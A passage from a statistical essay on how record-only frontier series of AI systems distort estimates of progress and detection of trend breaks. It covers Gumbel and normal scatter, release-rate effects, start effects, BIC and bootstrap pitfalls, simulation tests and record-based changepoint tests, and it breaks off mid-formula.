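The constant excess of σg depends on the Gumbel distribution's long upper tail. The normal distribution's upper tail thins out faster, so each doubling of the number of systems raises the expected best score by less than the previous doubling did. The best of 30 normal draws averages about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 60 averages 2.32, a gain of 0.28. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 adds only 0.19.

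If the scatter is normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, and N doubles every year, the excess slope is about 1.4 points a year when N is 30 and 1.0 when it is 1,000. Gumbel scatter with the same standard deviation gives 2.7 points a year at any N. A rough formula for the normal case is σg/√(2·ln N), where σ is now the standard deviation. The normal excess shrinks very slowly. Five years of doubling take N from 30 to about 1,000, and another ten would take it to a million, where the excess would still be about 0.7 points a year. Over the few years that most AI datasets cover, it would look constant.

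Thin tails also make records more sensitive to real improvement. In the small-drift approximation of Franke and colleagues, a given drift raises the hundredth draw's chance of setting a record about twice as much with normal scatter as with Gumbel scatter of the same standard deviation. Very heavy tails, which occasionally produce deviations many times the usual spread, make records less sensitive to improvement because the records then come mostly from extreme outliers. With the heaviest tails, the drift eventually stops mattering.

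At the other extreme, scatter can have a hard upper limit, so no system can exceed the trend by more than a fixed amount. Once there are enough releases to get close to that limit, having more of them adds almost nothing to the frontier. This may best describe compute in periods when every leading developer is already buying all the chips it can get.

### Could release growth explain the compute gap?

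Growth of 4.1x a year is 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, and growth of 5.3x is 0.72. For release growth alone to explain the gap, σg must equal 0.11 orders of magnitude a year.

The notable models scatter very widely around the trend. Epoch AI reports a mean squared error of 3.27 for a single trend line, which in base-ten logarithms means a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation would be 0.78 orders of magnitude, and using that as σ would put the necessary release growth at about 15% a year. But with so little scatter, the interval around the 4.1x slope would have been less than half as wide as the one Epoch AI found, so 1.8 must be right.

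If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard deviation of 1.8 makes σ about 1.4, and 8% annual growth in releases is enough to explain the gap. If the scatter is normal, its upper tail behaves like that of a Gumbel distribution with a smaller σ, about 0.7 when N is 30, so releases would have to grow about 17% a year to explain it.

Actual release growth was in this range or above it. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the number of notable models with a compute estimate has grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for all notable models. The 18% figure is the relevant one because a model without an estimate can't enter the compute series.

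| Scatter around the trend | Release growth needed for 5.3x | Frontier growth if releases grow 12% a year | Frontier growth if releases grow 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, σ = 1.4 | 8% a year | 5.9x | 7.0x |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.8 | 17% a year | 4.9x | 5.3x |

The close match in the bottom right corner is partly luck, since a different N or a slightly different tail would change the result. As an illustration, the table shows that growth in releases is large enough to account for the whole gap, so the gap doesn't prove that leading developers expanded faster than the rest.

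The timing of the slowdown suggests that growth in releases is not the full explanation. Steady growth in releases makes the frontier steeper by a steady amount, but frontier compute grew much faster than 5.3x a year before 2018 and about 4x a year afterwards. The number of notable models with compute estimates rose about 25% a year until 2021 and has dipped slightly since. That dip came too late to explain a slowdown in 2018, and Epoch AI attributes it mostly to late citations and undisclosed compute.

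The number of models close to the record is another check. If release growth steepens the frontier as the Gumbel model describes, the record pulls away from the field just fast enough to keep that number constant. With normal scatter, the number rises slowly. If the frontier and the field instead rise in parallel, the number should grow as fast as releases do, by 18% a year. Epoch AI counted notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run and found growth of 11% a year, which is between the two predictions. That could reflect a mixture of causes, but Epoch AI calls the trend weak, and the counts vary widely from year to year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 7, 19, 16 and 11 such models for 2020 to 2023.

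The slope for notable models is also uncertain as a baseline. Kumar and Manning point out that the notability criteria miss more models further from the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Leaving out small models raises the average, and if the share left out has grown over time, the 4.1x slope is too high. The gap between the frontier and the typical system would then be wider than it looks.

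Finally, the model treats training runs as independent draws, although companies plan their runs years ahead, watch each other's and set budgets accordingly. When a company decides to train a model ten times larger than any before it, it is misleading to attribute the result to luck.

### Lucky scores

A benchmark score is an estimate of what a system can do. A system can set a record because it is better than its predecessors or because its score overestimates its ability, and an analyst who keeps only the highest scores will include both kinds of system.

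The size of the error is easy to work out if both true ability and measurement error follow normal distributions. Let σ be the standard deviation of true ability around the trend and τ that of the error. If a system scores L points above average, then on average

L·τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of its lead is error. With σ = 5, τ = 2 and a lead of 10 points, that comes to 1.4 points. Averaging over all systems removes such errors, since the scores that are too high cancel those that are too low. In a record series the lucky ones stay in and most of the unlucky ones drop out.

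Measurement error of a constant size raises the frontier by a constant amount, so it doesn't change the slope. It distorts the slope when measurement gets better or worse over time. Suppose τ was 4 points in the first year of a series and is 1 point three years later, when benchmarks are better, while σ is 5 throughout. The combined standard deviation falls from 6.4 to 5.1. If the frontier is the best of about 30 systems, its measured lead over the average shrinks from 13.1 points to 10.4. The record line loses 2.7 points over the three years, so a true trend of 10 points a year looks like 9.1. If recent scores were noisier than early ones instead, progress would look faster than it was.

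Compute estimates for the largest models have probably become noisier because companies have stopped publishing details. The estimate for GPT-4 has a 90% range of 31-fold in either direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.9 orders of magnitude. If early estimates were exact and all recent ones were that uncertain, the error would raise the frontier by about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Spread over 14 years, this would turn growth of 4.1x a year into about 4.4x. That assumption is extreme, but increasing noise would still steepen the slope, as growth in the number of releases does.

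One remedy is to require a new record to win by a margin. Claude 3 Opus's narrow win over GPT-4 on the ECI would then not have counted. Gouet and colleagues worked out the chance of such a record for Gumbel scatter. If the margin is δ, in units of σ, the long-run chance is

(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c) + e^(δ−c))

In the example with 60 releases a year, a 2-point margin cuts the number of records from two a year to about 1.3. The margin removes the most doubtful record-setters, but part of the remaining systems' lead can still come from luck. The line through the remaining records sits about 2 points higher and has the same long-run slope.

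### Record points or a running maximum

Some analysts plot a frontier series as one point for each record, at its release date. Others plot the running maximum at regular intervals, often daily.

In the ten-release example, the yearly running maximum has a slope of 1.79 with one developer and 2.19 with two, while the record points have slopes of 1.77 and 2.17. The two series stay close because, with Gumbel scatter, the size of the record at any given release is independent of whether that release set it, as Franke and colleagues note. Record points therefore lie, on average, at the same height as the running maximum for the same date. Other kinds of scatter can put one series slightly above the other, but under steady drift both still have the same long-run slope.

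Trends fitted to the record points alone and to the same records carried forward daily differ more in how precise they seem than in slope. Carrying 17 records forward daily over four years produces 1,461 data points, 1,444 of which only repeat earlier scores. Statistical software that treats all of these points as independent will understate the margins of error, making them about nine times smaller than those for the record points.

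A long-standing record also counts more heavily in a running maximum than in a series of record points. GPT-4's score from March 2023 appears every day for almost a year in a daily running maximum, but only once among the record points. If the first developer in the example continues alone for five more years and never beats 20, the slope through the six record points stays at 1.77, because no new point is added. The slope of the yearly running maximum drops to 1.21.

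## How keeping only records creates, hides and moves breaks

Under steady conditions, the record line and the line through all systems have the same slope in the long run. But most AI datasets are short and conditions change, so a record series can bend while the underlying trend stays straight, or stay straight while the trend bends. In the examples below, the trend is straight unless stated otherwise. It rises by 10 points a year, the scatter is Gumbel with σ = 5, and developers release 60 systems a year.

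### A slowdown at the start

Early systems have few rivals, so the running maximum climbs too fast at the start of a dataset.

With Gumbel scatter, the expected height of the running maximum depends on the logarithm of the weighted number of systems so far. The newest release makes up a share p_n of that number, equal to its chance of setting a record, so the nth release raises the expected maximum by

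−ln(1 − p_n)

in units of σ. The table gives the rise for a drift of 0.1σ per release, with p_n from the formula of Franke and colleagues.

| Release | Chance of a record | Expected rise of the maximum | True drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.744 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.277 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.163 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 11% | 0.117 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 10% | 0.102 | 0.1 |

The first ten releases bring 3.3 records on average, and releases 31 to 40 bring about one.

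This flattening is gradual, but a two-line fit can only represent it as a kink. The best pair of joined lines through the expected maximum of all 40 releases bends at about release 7, where the slope falls from 0.38 to 0.12 per release. Its squared error is about 90% lower than that of a single line. Random scatter would make the bend less clear in real data, but a criterion such as BIC could still easily favour a model with a slowdown that never happened. Epoch AI has acknowledged a related limitation of its method for detecting accelerations, which assumes a single breakpoint although real accelerations may be more continuous.

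The effect also occurs when the scatter is normal rather than Gumbel. In *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012) calculated the average height of records for normal scatter with a small drift. Early in a series, the drift raises the average record by only about two-thirds as much as the trend has risen. Most of the early rise in records comes from the growing number of attempts.

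Epoch AI's extended capability series, which starts in December 2021, shows what the start effect can look like. Four of its first five models set records, and the maximum rose by 14.6 points in 97 days. Only GPT-4 raised it again in the following year. Some of the early rise was surely real, but it is not a reliable measure of the pace of progress at the time, and the early scores are very uncertain. Because the start effect makes the early slope too steep, it can also hide a real acceleration later in the series.

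An analyst can check whether a kink is a start effect by deleting the first 20 releases and recomputing the records. A false kink will reappear a few releases after the new start, while a real one will stay where it was. Starting the fit later avoids the false kink only if the early systems still count when the records are computed. In the example, the expected maximum then rises by 0.106 per release between releases 21 and 40, close to the true 0.1.

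### A jump in the release rate

If the release rate is suddenly multiplied by k and stays there, the frontier eventually gains σ·ln k, but not at a steady pace. Its expected slope s years after the change is

b·k / (k − (k − 1)·e^(−bs/σ))

The slope immediately jumps from b to kb, then decays back towards b with a time constant of σ/b, which is six months here. With k = 2, the slope rises from 10 to 20 points a year, then falls to about 12 after six months and 10.7 after a year. The total gain is 3.5 points, of which 3.1 come in the first year.

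An analyst who fits a line to that first year finds a slope of 13.1 points a year and may report an acceleration of nearly a third. With four years of data after the change, the fitted slope is only 10.9. An apparent acceleration is therefore suspicious if it shrinks as data accumulate, until it looks more like a small jump in level. When the underlying trend really accelerates, the frontier slope rises gradually towards the new rate. If the trend went from 10 to 20 points a year, the frontier slope would still be 10 on the first day, then 17.6 after six months and 19.6 after a year.

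Conversely, if the release rate halves, the frontier slope immediately drops to 5 points a year and recovers to 8.8 after a year, so many companies leaving the field at once could look like a technical slowdown.

The simplest check is to plot the frontier with the number of releases per quarter beneath it. That requires knowing how many attempts there were, which Wergen describes as the main obstacle in sport, where usually only the best performances stay on the leaderboard. The analyst should also check whether the change in releases is large enough to explain the break. Krug recounts that Yang estimated that the number of Olympic athletes grew by about 8% from one Games to the next. That growth alone would give each Games only a 7% chance of a new record in an event, far below the observed frequency, so the growth was too small to support Yang's explanation.

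In the ECI data, the release rate stayed near 60 a year until the end of 2025, then rose to about 94 a year in the first seven and a half months of 2026. An increase of that size would add 0.45σ to the record. If σ is between 2 and 5 points, that could account for 0.9 to 2.3 of the 7.4 points the record gained in that period. This is enough to affect a claim about 2026, but it would leave most of the rise unexplained.

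More frequent releases can also raise a running maximum when luck plays no part. Suppose a developer improves steadily by 10 points a year and releases once a year. A running maximum carried forward daily is then six months out of date on average. If the developer switches to a release every two months, the average delay falls to one month, and the series gains about 4 points even though the developer is improving no faster. Epoch AI guards against this by drawing straight lines between successive records instead of carrying each one forward, because a higher cadence "mechanically looks like faster progress". Interpolation solves this problem, but when more attempts produce higher records by luck, as described above, the interpolated line runs through those higher records too.

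### The compute slowdown of 2018

The slowdown in frontier training compute came about eight years into data that start in 2010. Could it be a start effect?

With the notable models' growth of 4.1x a year and a Gumbel σ of 1.4 orders of magnitude, the start effect fades with a time constant of 2.3 years. If no earlier systems competed, the expected frontier growth would be 11x a year after two years, 5.5x after four and 4.3x after eight. It would average 6.5x a year from the end of the first year to the end of the eighth. An analyst who compared only the average growth before and after 2018 could therefore attribute much of the difference to the start effect.

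The start effect can't be the main explanation for the kink in January 2018 because it fades too early. Almost all of the flattening it causes happens in the first few years, so a two-line fit should bend around 2012. Between 2016 and 2018, the effect would lower growth only from 4.6x to 4.3x. It would fade even sooner with a smaller σ near the top or a ranking that included systems from before 2010. It may well have steepened the early part of the compute series.

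A change in release growth is a better candidate because it can change the frontier's slope at any date. Release growth at a rate g adds σg to the slope, so a fall in g lowers the slope permanently. Epoch AI found that the frontier grew 6.9x a year in data up to mid-2020. For that rate to slow to 4x, σg would have to fall by 0.24 orders of magnitude a year. With a σ of 1.4, release growth would have to fall from 18% a year to zero. With a σ of 0.7, which is closer to the upper tail of normal scatter, it would have to fall from about 40% a year to zero.

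The recorded counts slowed by a comparable amount, but only after 2021, and any effect on the frontier would have come later still. Slower release growth could explain the 2018 slowdown only if serious attempts at very large training runs levelled off around then while the count of notable models kept rising. That is possible, but nobody appears to have shown it.

### A change in spread

The frontier's lead over the average system depends on σ, so a change in σ moves the frontier even if the average stays on trend. In the example, raising σ from 5 to 6 increases the lead from 17.0 to 21.5 points. If the change takes a year, the frontier rises by about 14.5 points that year instead of 10. This could happen when some developers take a risky new approach that works very well for a few and badly for the rest.

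When the spread narrows, the lead shrinks, but the running maximum can't fall. If σ drops suddenly from 5 to 4, the lead falls to 12.7 points, and the record stays flat for roughly five months while the trend makes up the 4.3-point difference. A widening spread therefore tends to look like an acceleration or a jump, and a narrowing spread like a plateau.

Krug showed that changing scatter can strongly affect the number of records even without a trend. If normally distributed scatter around a fixed average widens as a power of time, the number of records among n values eventually grows with the square of ln n, rather than with ln n as it would if the scatter were constant. In a simple case where the scatter narrows and has a hard upper limit, only a finite number of records ever occur.

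The spread of the ECI scores has changed a great deal. The table summarises the data Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Year | Releases | Average score | Standard deviation | Record at end of period | Record minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 102.8 | 14.1 | 126.2 | 23.4 |
| 2024 | 62 | 120.0 | 12.4 | 142.7 | 22.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 142.0 | 6.0 | 155.1 | 13.1 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 58 | 151.9 | 5.4 | 162.5 | 10.6 |

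From 2023 to 2026, the average rose by 49 points and the record by 36. Records alone don't show how quickly the rest of the field caught up, and using the average to track the best systems would overestimate how quickly they improved.

Part of the narrowing probably comes from the choice of models. The lowest score rose from 87.3 among 2024 releases to 127.7 among 2025 releases. Weak models can hardly have improved by 40 points in a year, so Epoch AI must have included fewer tiny ones. But the distance from the median to the top tenth also fell, from about 14 points in 2023 to 6.5 in 2026, and that measure doesn't depend on how badly the weakest models score. The upper half of the scatter is the better place to check for a spread effect, because the lower half has little influence on records.

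The shape of the scatter also affects how extreme records are. In European temperature data from 1980 to 2010, Wergen and colleagues found that warm records in July and August became more extreme than cold ones, as expected from the warming trend. In January and February, cold records were more extreme despite the warming, because winter temperatures have a long tail on the cold side.

### Plateaus and catch-up

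One exceptional system can keep a record series flat for a long time. If a system scores 10 points above the frontier line and the trend is 10 points a year, the trend will take about a year to catch up. The running maximum stays flat until then, so a two-line fit to its daily values will put a kink at the moment of catch-up, with a slope of zero before it and 10 points a year after. The later slope is correct, but the apparent acceleration is only a return to the existing trend.

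Long plateaus are also common even when no system looks exceptional. Records in the example arrive twice a year on average, and the waits between them are approximately exponentially distributed, so one wait in seven lasts longer than a year. About four out of five five-year series contain at least one plateau of a year or more. Waits are longer still in data without a trend. Krug notes that the expected time until the next record is then infinite, although the previous record lies, on average, about halfway between the start of the series and the latest record. A trend makes the expected wait finite, but the timing remains very irregular.

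GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days by Epoch AI's count. The models that led after it held the record for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for more than 98 days. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 set the latest record on 9 June 2026, and none of the 20 later releases up to 13 August beat it. This 65-day pause is not evidence of a slowdown. If waits between records are exponential with a median of seven weeks, 40% of them last at least that long, and two of the 20 releases came within 1.5 points of the record.

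The length of that pause depends on small revisions to the index. In the edition that Epoch AI used to compare leads, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.3, so Claude Fable 5 never led. If the September edition had kept that order, the pause would have lasted 112 days by mid-August, the longest since GPT-4's. A pause of that length would still occur about one time in five.

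To test whether one system causes a break, the analyst can remove it, recompute the running maximum from all the remaining systems, and refit the trend. The recomputation is needed because some systems that fell short of the removed one become records. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI used a related check, dropping each record in turn, or each consecutive tenth of a daily series, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

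### Real breaks that show up late

Suppose the trend, which has been straight so far, really slows from 10 points a year to 5. Systems released before the change came from the faster trend, so they stay competitive for a while, though an unusually good new release can still beat them. The frontier slope falls gradually, from 10 points a year on the day of the change to 7.2 after six months, 6.1 after a year and 5.4 after two.

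If the trend changes from b to b′, the frontier lines before and after cross later than the true break by

σ·ln(b/b′) / (b − b′)

For a slowdown from 10 to 5 points a year, the delay is about eight months. An acceleration from 10 to 20 points a year moves the break by about four months. The delay is proportional to σ. An analyst linking a break to an event, such as the release of a new type of model, should therefore expect the frontier break to come after the change in the underlying trend.

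The delay is worst when progress stops completely. New systems no longer improve on average, but some still beat the record by chance, so the expected record rises by another 5.5 points in the first year and 2.6 in the second. The record couldn't fall even if new systems became worse.

A year without a record is also weak evidence that progress has stopped. In the example, the chance of such a year is about 33% if progress has stopped and about 14% if it continues as before, so it is only about two and a half times as likely under a complete stop. Two years without a record, with chances of 20% and 2%, are much stronger evidence, but that evidence comes very late. With a σ of 2, which may be closer to the scatter among leading AI developers, one year would be enough, because the chances would be 17% and 0.7%.

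Counting only records can also make a real acceleration hard to see. Wergen and colleagues studied European temperatures, which showed no clear trend from 1950 to 1980 and then rose steadily. Until 1980, warm records became rarer in proportion to 1/n, as they do without a trend. When the warming began, their frequency levelled off at about 12 a year per location instead of rising. The ratio of warm to cold records passed two only after 2000.

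### Real breaks that the full series hides

Using every system avoids most of these problems, but it can hide a change that happens only at the top. Suppose the leading developers account for 6 of the 60 releases a year, and their trend doubles from 10 to 20 points a year while everyone else's stays at 10. The average trend rises only from 10 to 11. With a standard deviation of 14 points and two years of data on each side of the break, the standard error of the estimated change would be about 3 points a year, which is too large to detect a change of 1 point a year.

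In September 2024, the record in the ECI data made its largest single jump, while the average score of newly released systems fell. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points. In the following week, Alibaba released six sizes of its Qwen2.5-Coder model, the smallest with half a billion parameters, and they scored between 87 and 119. The 12 systems released that month averaged 119.6, down from 123.8 for the six released in July.

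Cheap and small models will always be numerous, because a developer can train many of them for the price of one flagship. Developers also build them with a different goal, which is to get the best score for a given size or cost. An analyst can look for a hidden break by fitting flagships and small models separately, provided they are separated by size, price or the developer's own label. Separating them by score would bring back the selection problem.

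A change in the mix of models can also create a break in the full series. The average ECI score rose by 22 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with 17 the year before, but the weakest models had almost disappeared from the data by then. The apparent acceleration may be due as much to a change in which models Epoch AI tested as to improvements in the models developers built.

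## Testing for a break when the data are records

A record series can bend even when progress is steady, so a kink that improves the fit doesn't by itself show that progress changed. The analyst also needs to know how much adding a kink would improve the fit if the trend were steady, given the same selection of records and the same search for a break date.

### Why a lower BIC can mislead

Most analysts use BIC to compare a single line with two joined lines. The BIC formula is an approximation for large samples of independent points, but a frontier series often has fewer than 20 points, and they depend on each other. A single lucky system can leave several records in a row above the line, which looks like a bend.

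Carrying records forward daily makes this worse. With 17 record points, BIC favors a kink over a straight line only if the kink cuts the squared error by more than 28%, but if the same records fill 1,461 days, a cut of 1% is enough. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI used BIC to choose between a straight line and a kink on daily series as well as on record points, though it then judged the curves by how well they predicted later data.

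Searching for the break date also raises the risk of a false alarm. BIC treats the date like any other estimated quantity, but if there is no break, the date has no true value and the search finds the one that best fits the noise. This is like running several tests and reporting the best one. If there is no break, five independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Neighbouring dates give similar fits, so searching 5,000 dates is equivalent to running far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but more than one. *TasteVal* placed its break using the highest of many Chow F-statistics, which therefore needs a stricter threshold than a single F-statistic at a date chosen in advance.

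Finally, the BIC formula has no term for how the analyst chose the points. For a series of 17 records from 149 systems, n is 17 and the other 132 systems don't enter the formula, even though they affect the shape of the record series, for example through the start effect.

Testing each curve on data not used to fit it is a better safeguard. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months. A curve whose break date only fits noise should predict badly. But the later points are records too, so a curve can still predict them well by describing the effects of selection.

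### Why the bootstrap doesn't repair this

Because the bootstrap draws systems with replacement, any one of n systems is missing from a resample with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. The highest-scoring system therefore appears in about 63% of resamples. The maximum in those resamples is the same as in the original data, and in the rest it is lower. New data would almost never have exactly the same maximum, and would sometimes have a higher one. Bickel and Freedman showed in 1981 that this mismatch persists however large the sample, so the bootstrap can't give a valid margin of error for a maximum.

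A running maximum has this problem at every date. Each record-setter is missing from 37% of resamples, and without it the frontier is lower until the next record. The resampled frontier can never rise above the original. Intervals for a slope or break date computed from these frontiers may be too wide or too narrow, and the analyst can't tell which from the resamples alone.

Some analysts resample the records instead of the systems. A resample of 17 records, drawn with replacement, contains about 11 different ones on average. If chance put a bend in the original series, most resamples will contain it too. Epoch AI found that a kink had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 such resamples of its capability records. This shows how much the result depends on individual records, not how likely the break is to be real. The same is true of Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute, in which kinks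 were preferred in 100% of resamples.

The standard remedy is to draw smaller resamples, of m systems instead of n. As the dataset grows, m should grow more slowly than n, so that m/n keeps shrinking. With 149 systems, the top system appears in only 18% of resamples of 30 and 8% of resamples of 12.

Smaller resamples also have drawbacks. The analyst has to convert the variation among resamples of 30 into a margin of error for 149, which requires knowing how the variability of the maximum changes with sample size. Cutting the number of systems to a fifth also lowers the frontier by about 1.6σ if the scatter is Gumbel. The theory covers the maximum of draws from a single distribution, so using it for the date of a kink in a rising frontier extends it well beyond that case.

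### A simulation test

A more direct method is to simulate complete datasets in which progress is steady and run the break search on them. The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that all systems follow one straight trend.

1. Fit one straight trend to all releases, not only the records, and measure the scatter around it.
2. Keep the real release dates, including the quiet months and the days with several releases.
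3. Give each release a new score, equal to the height of the trend on that date plus a random draw from the scatter.
4. Extract the records from the new scores by the same rule as in the real data.
5. Run the same break search on these records, with the same restrictions on the date, and note how much the kink improves BIC.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times and count how often the BIC gain is at least as large as the real one.

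If the gain in r of R simulated datasets matches or exceeds the real gain, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1). For Epoch AI's April 2024 kink, the gain to match would be 3.4 units. The simulated datasets contain no break, so any kink found in them is a false alarm. The simulations do include the start effect, the dependence between records and the freedom to choose a break date, so the test accounts for all three without separate corrections.

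Gouet and colleagues used the same kind of simulation to check a record count. They fitted a straight line to average July maximum temperatures in Zaragoza, Spain, from 1951 to 2019, and found warming of 0.048°C a year. In 17 of the 69 years, the temperature was a record or within 1°C of the standing record. They simulated the fitted line with random scatter a million times. The middle 95% of the simulated counts ran from 8 to 26, so steady warming could easily have produced the observed 17.

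To measure how often the search would detect a real break, the analyst can run the same program with a kink of the claimed size added to the trend in step 3. Epoch AI similarly used artificial data with a known break to test its method for detecting accelerations, in the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI. If the search would usually miss a kink that size, failing to find one in the real data is only weak evidence that there was no break.

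### What the simulation has to get right

The upper tail of the scatter matters most, because it produces the records. A normal distribution fitted to all systems can be badly wrong there. The ECI data for 2023 have a standard deviation of 14 points, largely because of very weak models. A normal distribution that wide would also generate very strong models, and the simulated frontier would be much too high. The analyst can instead draw from the observed deviations around the trend, but then no simulated system can beat the trend by more than any real system did. Several distributions are worth trying, with the p-value reported for each.

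A simple check is to compare the number of records in the simulations with the real number. For example, Gumbel scatter with a σ of 5 produces far fewer records than the ECI has, so a p-value from that simulation would be unreliable even with many runs.

A test of whether the average trend changed should also let the simulated scatter narrow as the scatter of ECI scores did. Measurement error may have shrunk too. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the interval for GPT-4's score was 18 points wide, compared with 3 points for GPT-5.1, partly because GPT-5.1 is so close to GPT-5, one of the two models that fix the scale.

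Step 3 treats releases as independent, but developers often release several sizes of the same model on the same day, and they build on their previous systems. To account for this dependence, the analyst can make a single draw for each model family, or give each developer its own trend so that a strong developer stays strong from one release to the next.

Keeping release dates fixed while simulating new scores is harder to defend if the dates depend on the scores, because the simulation removes that dependence. A company might hold back a model that fails to beat its rivals, or release one early if it does. Releases would then cluster around records, and weak attempts would never enter the data. One alternative is to simulate candidate models at a steady rate and release only those that beat their developer's previous best. If the p-value is 2% with fixed dates and 20% with this rule, the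 evidence for a break depends on how developers decide what to release, which outsiders can't observe.

### Counting records

Some tests use only the number and timing of the records, so they need no assumption about the shape of the scatter. Foster and Stuart proposed two in 1954. Both use counts of upper records (the ordinary kind) and lower records, which fall below every earlier value. The first value counts as neither. The statistic d is the number of upper records minus the number of lower records, and s is their sum.

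Without a trend, d averages zero, because new highs and new lows are equally likely. A rising trend increases d by producing more highs and fewer lows. If the spread grows instead, both kinds of record become more common, and s increases. With neither change, the variance of d and the mean of s both equal 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) for n values.

In the December 2025 data, Epoch AI found 17 upper records among 149 models. If the models came from one fixed distribution, they would produce 5.6 upper records on average, including the first model, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the chance of at least 17 would be less than one in 100,000. After the first model, only GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-1.3B set lower records, both in 2022. This gives a d of 14, more than four times its standard deviation of 3.0.

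These counts show that AI models improved, but not whether the trend had a break. The null hypothesis assumes no progress, so a steady trend contradicts it just as an acceleration does. The number of lower records also depends on how many tiny models Epoch AI chose to test.

### Castillo-Mateo's changepoint test

A test for a change needs to use the timing of the records as well as their number. In *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records*, Castillo-Mateo (2021) compared the number of records up to each point in a series with the number expected without a trend.

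Let N_t be the number of records among the first t values, E_t its expected value and V_t its variance. Without a trend, E_t is the sum of 1/k for k from 1 to t, and V_t is the sum of (1/k)(1 − 1/k). For a series of T values, the test statistic is

K = max over t of |(N_t − E_t) − (V_t/V_T)·(N_T − E_T)| / √V_T

The first bracket is the surplus of records up to time t. The second term subtracts the part of the final surplus that would have built up by then if the surplus had grown in proportion to the variance. A large K means the surplus built up unusually early or late, and the t that gives the maximum is the estimated date of the change.

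In a long trendless series, K follows the Kolmogorov distribution, the distribution of the largest distance from zero of a random path that starts and ends at zero. The p-value is

P(K ≥ x) = 2·(e^(−2x²) − e^(−8x²) + e^(−18x²) − …)

A K of 1.36 is significant at the 5% level, whatever the distribution of the original values. Castillo-Mateo also built versions that use d and s instead of the upper records, and checked the false alarm rate on 10,000 simulated series with no trend.

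| Length of series | Upper records | Version with d | Version with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

All these rates should be 5%, so the test raises slightly too few false alarms, which is the safer direction for an error.

The test's power, or its chance of detecting a real change, is modest for a single series. Castillo-Mateo simulated series of 100 values that had no trend at first and then rose steadily. For the test to detect the change at least 85% of the time, a rise that began after the 25th value had to be about 0.05 standard deviations per step. A rise that began after the 50th had to be about 0.10 per step, or five standard deviations by the end. Combining 12 independent series reduced these figures to 0.02 and 0.03. It is hard to get independent series from AI benchmarks, because many of them test the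 same models.

In preliminary trials, the test was poor at detecting a sudden jump in the average. It also has little power to detect a decline in a single series, because a decline can at most stop new records from appearing, and long gaps between records are common even without a trend.

As with a kink in the frontier, the estimated date tends to be late. Castillo-Mateo applied the test to temperatures in Madrid from 1940 to 2019. For the hottest day of each year, the main version dated the change to 1990, while a standard test that uses all the yearly values dated it to 1977. For annual averages, the two tests gave 1994 and 1980, respectively. When Castillo-Mateo combined 58 uncorrelated daily series, the estimated date was earlier, at 1977.

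### Replacing 1/n with a steady trend

For the 149 models in order of release, the formula gives a K of about 4.0, far above 1.36. The estimated change comes just before Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, less than six weeks before Epoch AI's kink. A steady trend could produce much the same result, so the agreement between these two very different methods does not by itself confirm a break.

Suppose the scatter is Gumbel and the trend rises by 0.1σ with every release. The model then predicts 16.9 records in 149 releases, almost exactly the real number. If records arrived exactly as often as the model predicts, with no break, K would still be about 2.7, with a p-value of about one in a million. The estimated change would come near the 40th release, in November 2023.

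A better test replaces 1/k with p_k, the chance that release k sets a record under steady drift. E_t becomes the sum of p_k, and V_t becomes the sum of p_k(1 − p_k). Gouet and colleagues note that when the scatter is Gumbel, whether one release sets a record is independent of whether another does, even with a steady trend. The Kolmogorov distribution therefore still applies to long series if the analyst knows the drift.

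With a drift of 0.1σ per release, K falls from 4.0 to 0.73, and the p-value is about 0.66. The timing of the records is therefore compatible with a steady trend. This is weak evidence against an acceleration, because 17 records don't give the test much power. Estimating the drift from the same 17 records also tends to make K smaller. The analyst can correct for this by re-estimating the drift in each simulated dataset.

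The calculation treats releases as evenly spaced. To use the real dates, the analyst can set the chance that release n breaks the record to

p_n = 1 / Σ e^(−b(t_n − t_i)/σ)

where the sum covers every release i up to and including n, t_i is the date of release i in years and b is the yearly slope. A release after a long gap then has a better chance than one that comes a day after its rivals.

For normal scatter, Wergen and colleagues give an approximation for small drift:

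p_n ≈ 1/n + (c/σ)·(2√π/e²)·√(ln(n²/8π))

Here c is the rise per release and σ is the standard deviation. If c is 0.005σ, the 50th release has a 2.5% chance of setting a record, compared with 2.0% if there were no rise. The formula suits climate data, in which the yearly warming is tiny compared with the variation in weather. Drift in the ECI is too strong for the formula, so an analyst who prefers to assume normal scatter should simulate the chances of a record.

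A change in the record rate doesn't necessarily mean a change in slope, since halving the spread has the same effect as doubling the slope. The test also doesn't account for the size of each record, so Claude 3 Opus's narrow win over GPT-4 counts as much as o1-mini's big jump.

### The likelihood of a record series

A method that the statistician Richard L. Smith published in 1988 uses the size of each record, along with the information that other attempts failed. The analyst looks for the trend with the highest likelihood, which for records is

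L = ∏ f(x_i − μ(t_i)) × ∏ F(r_i − μ(t_i))

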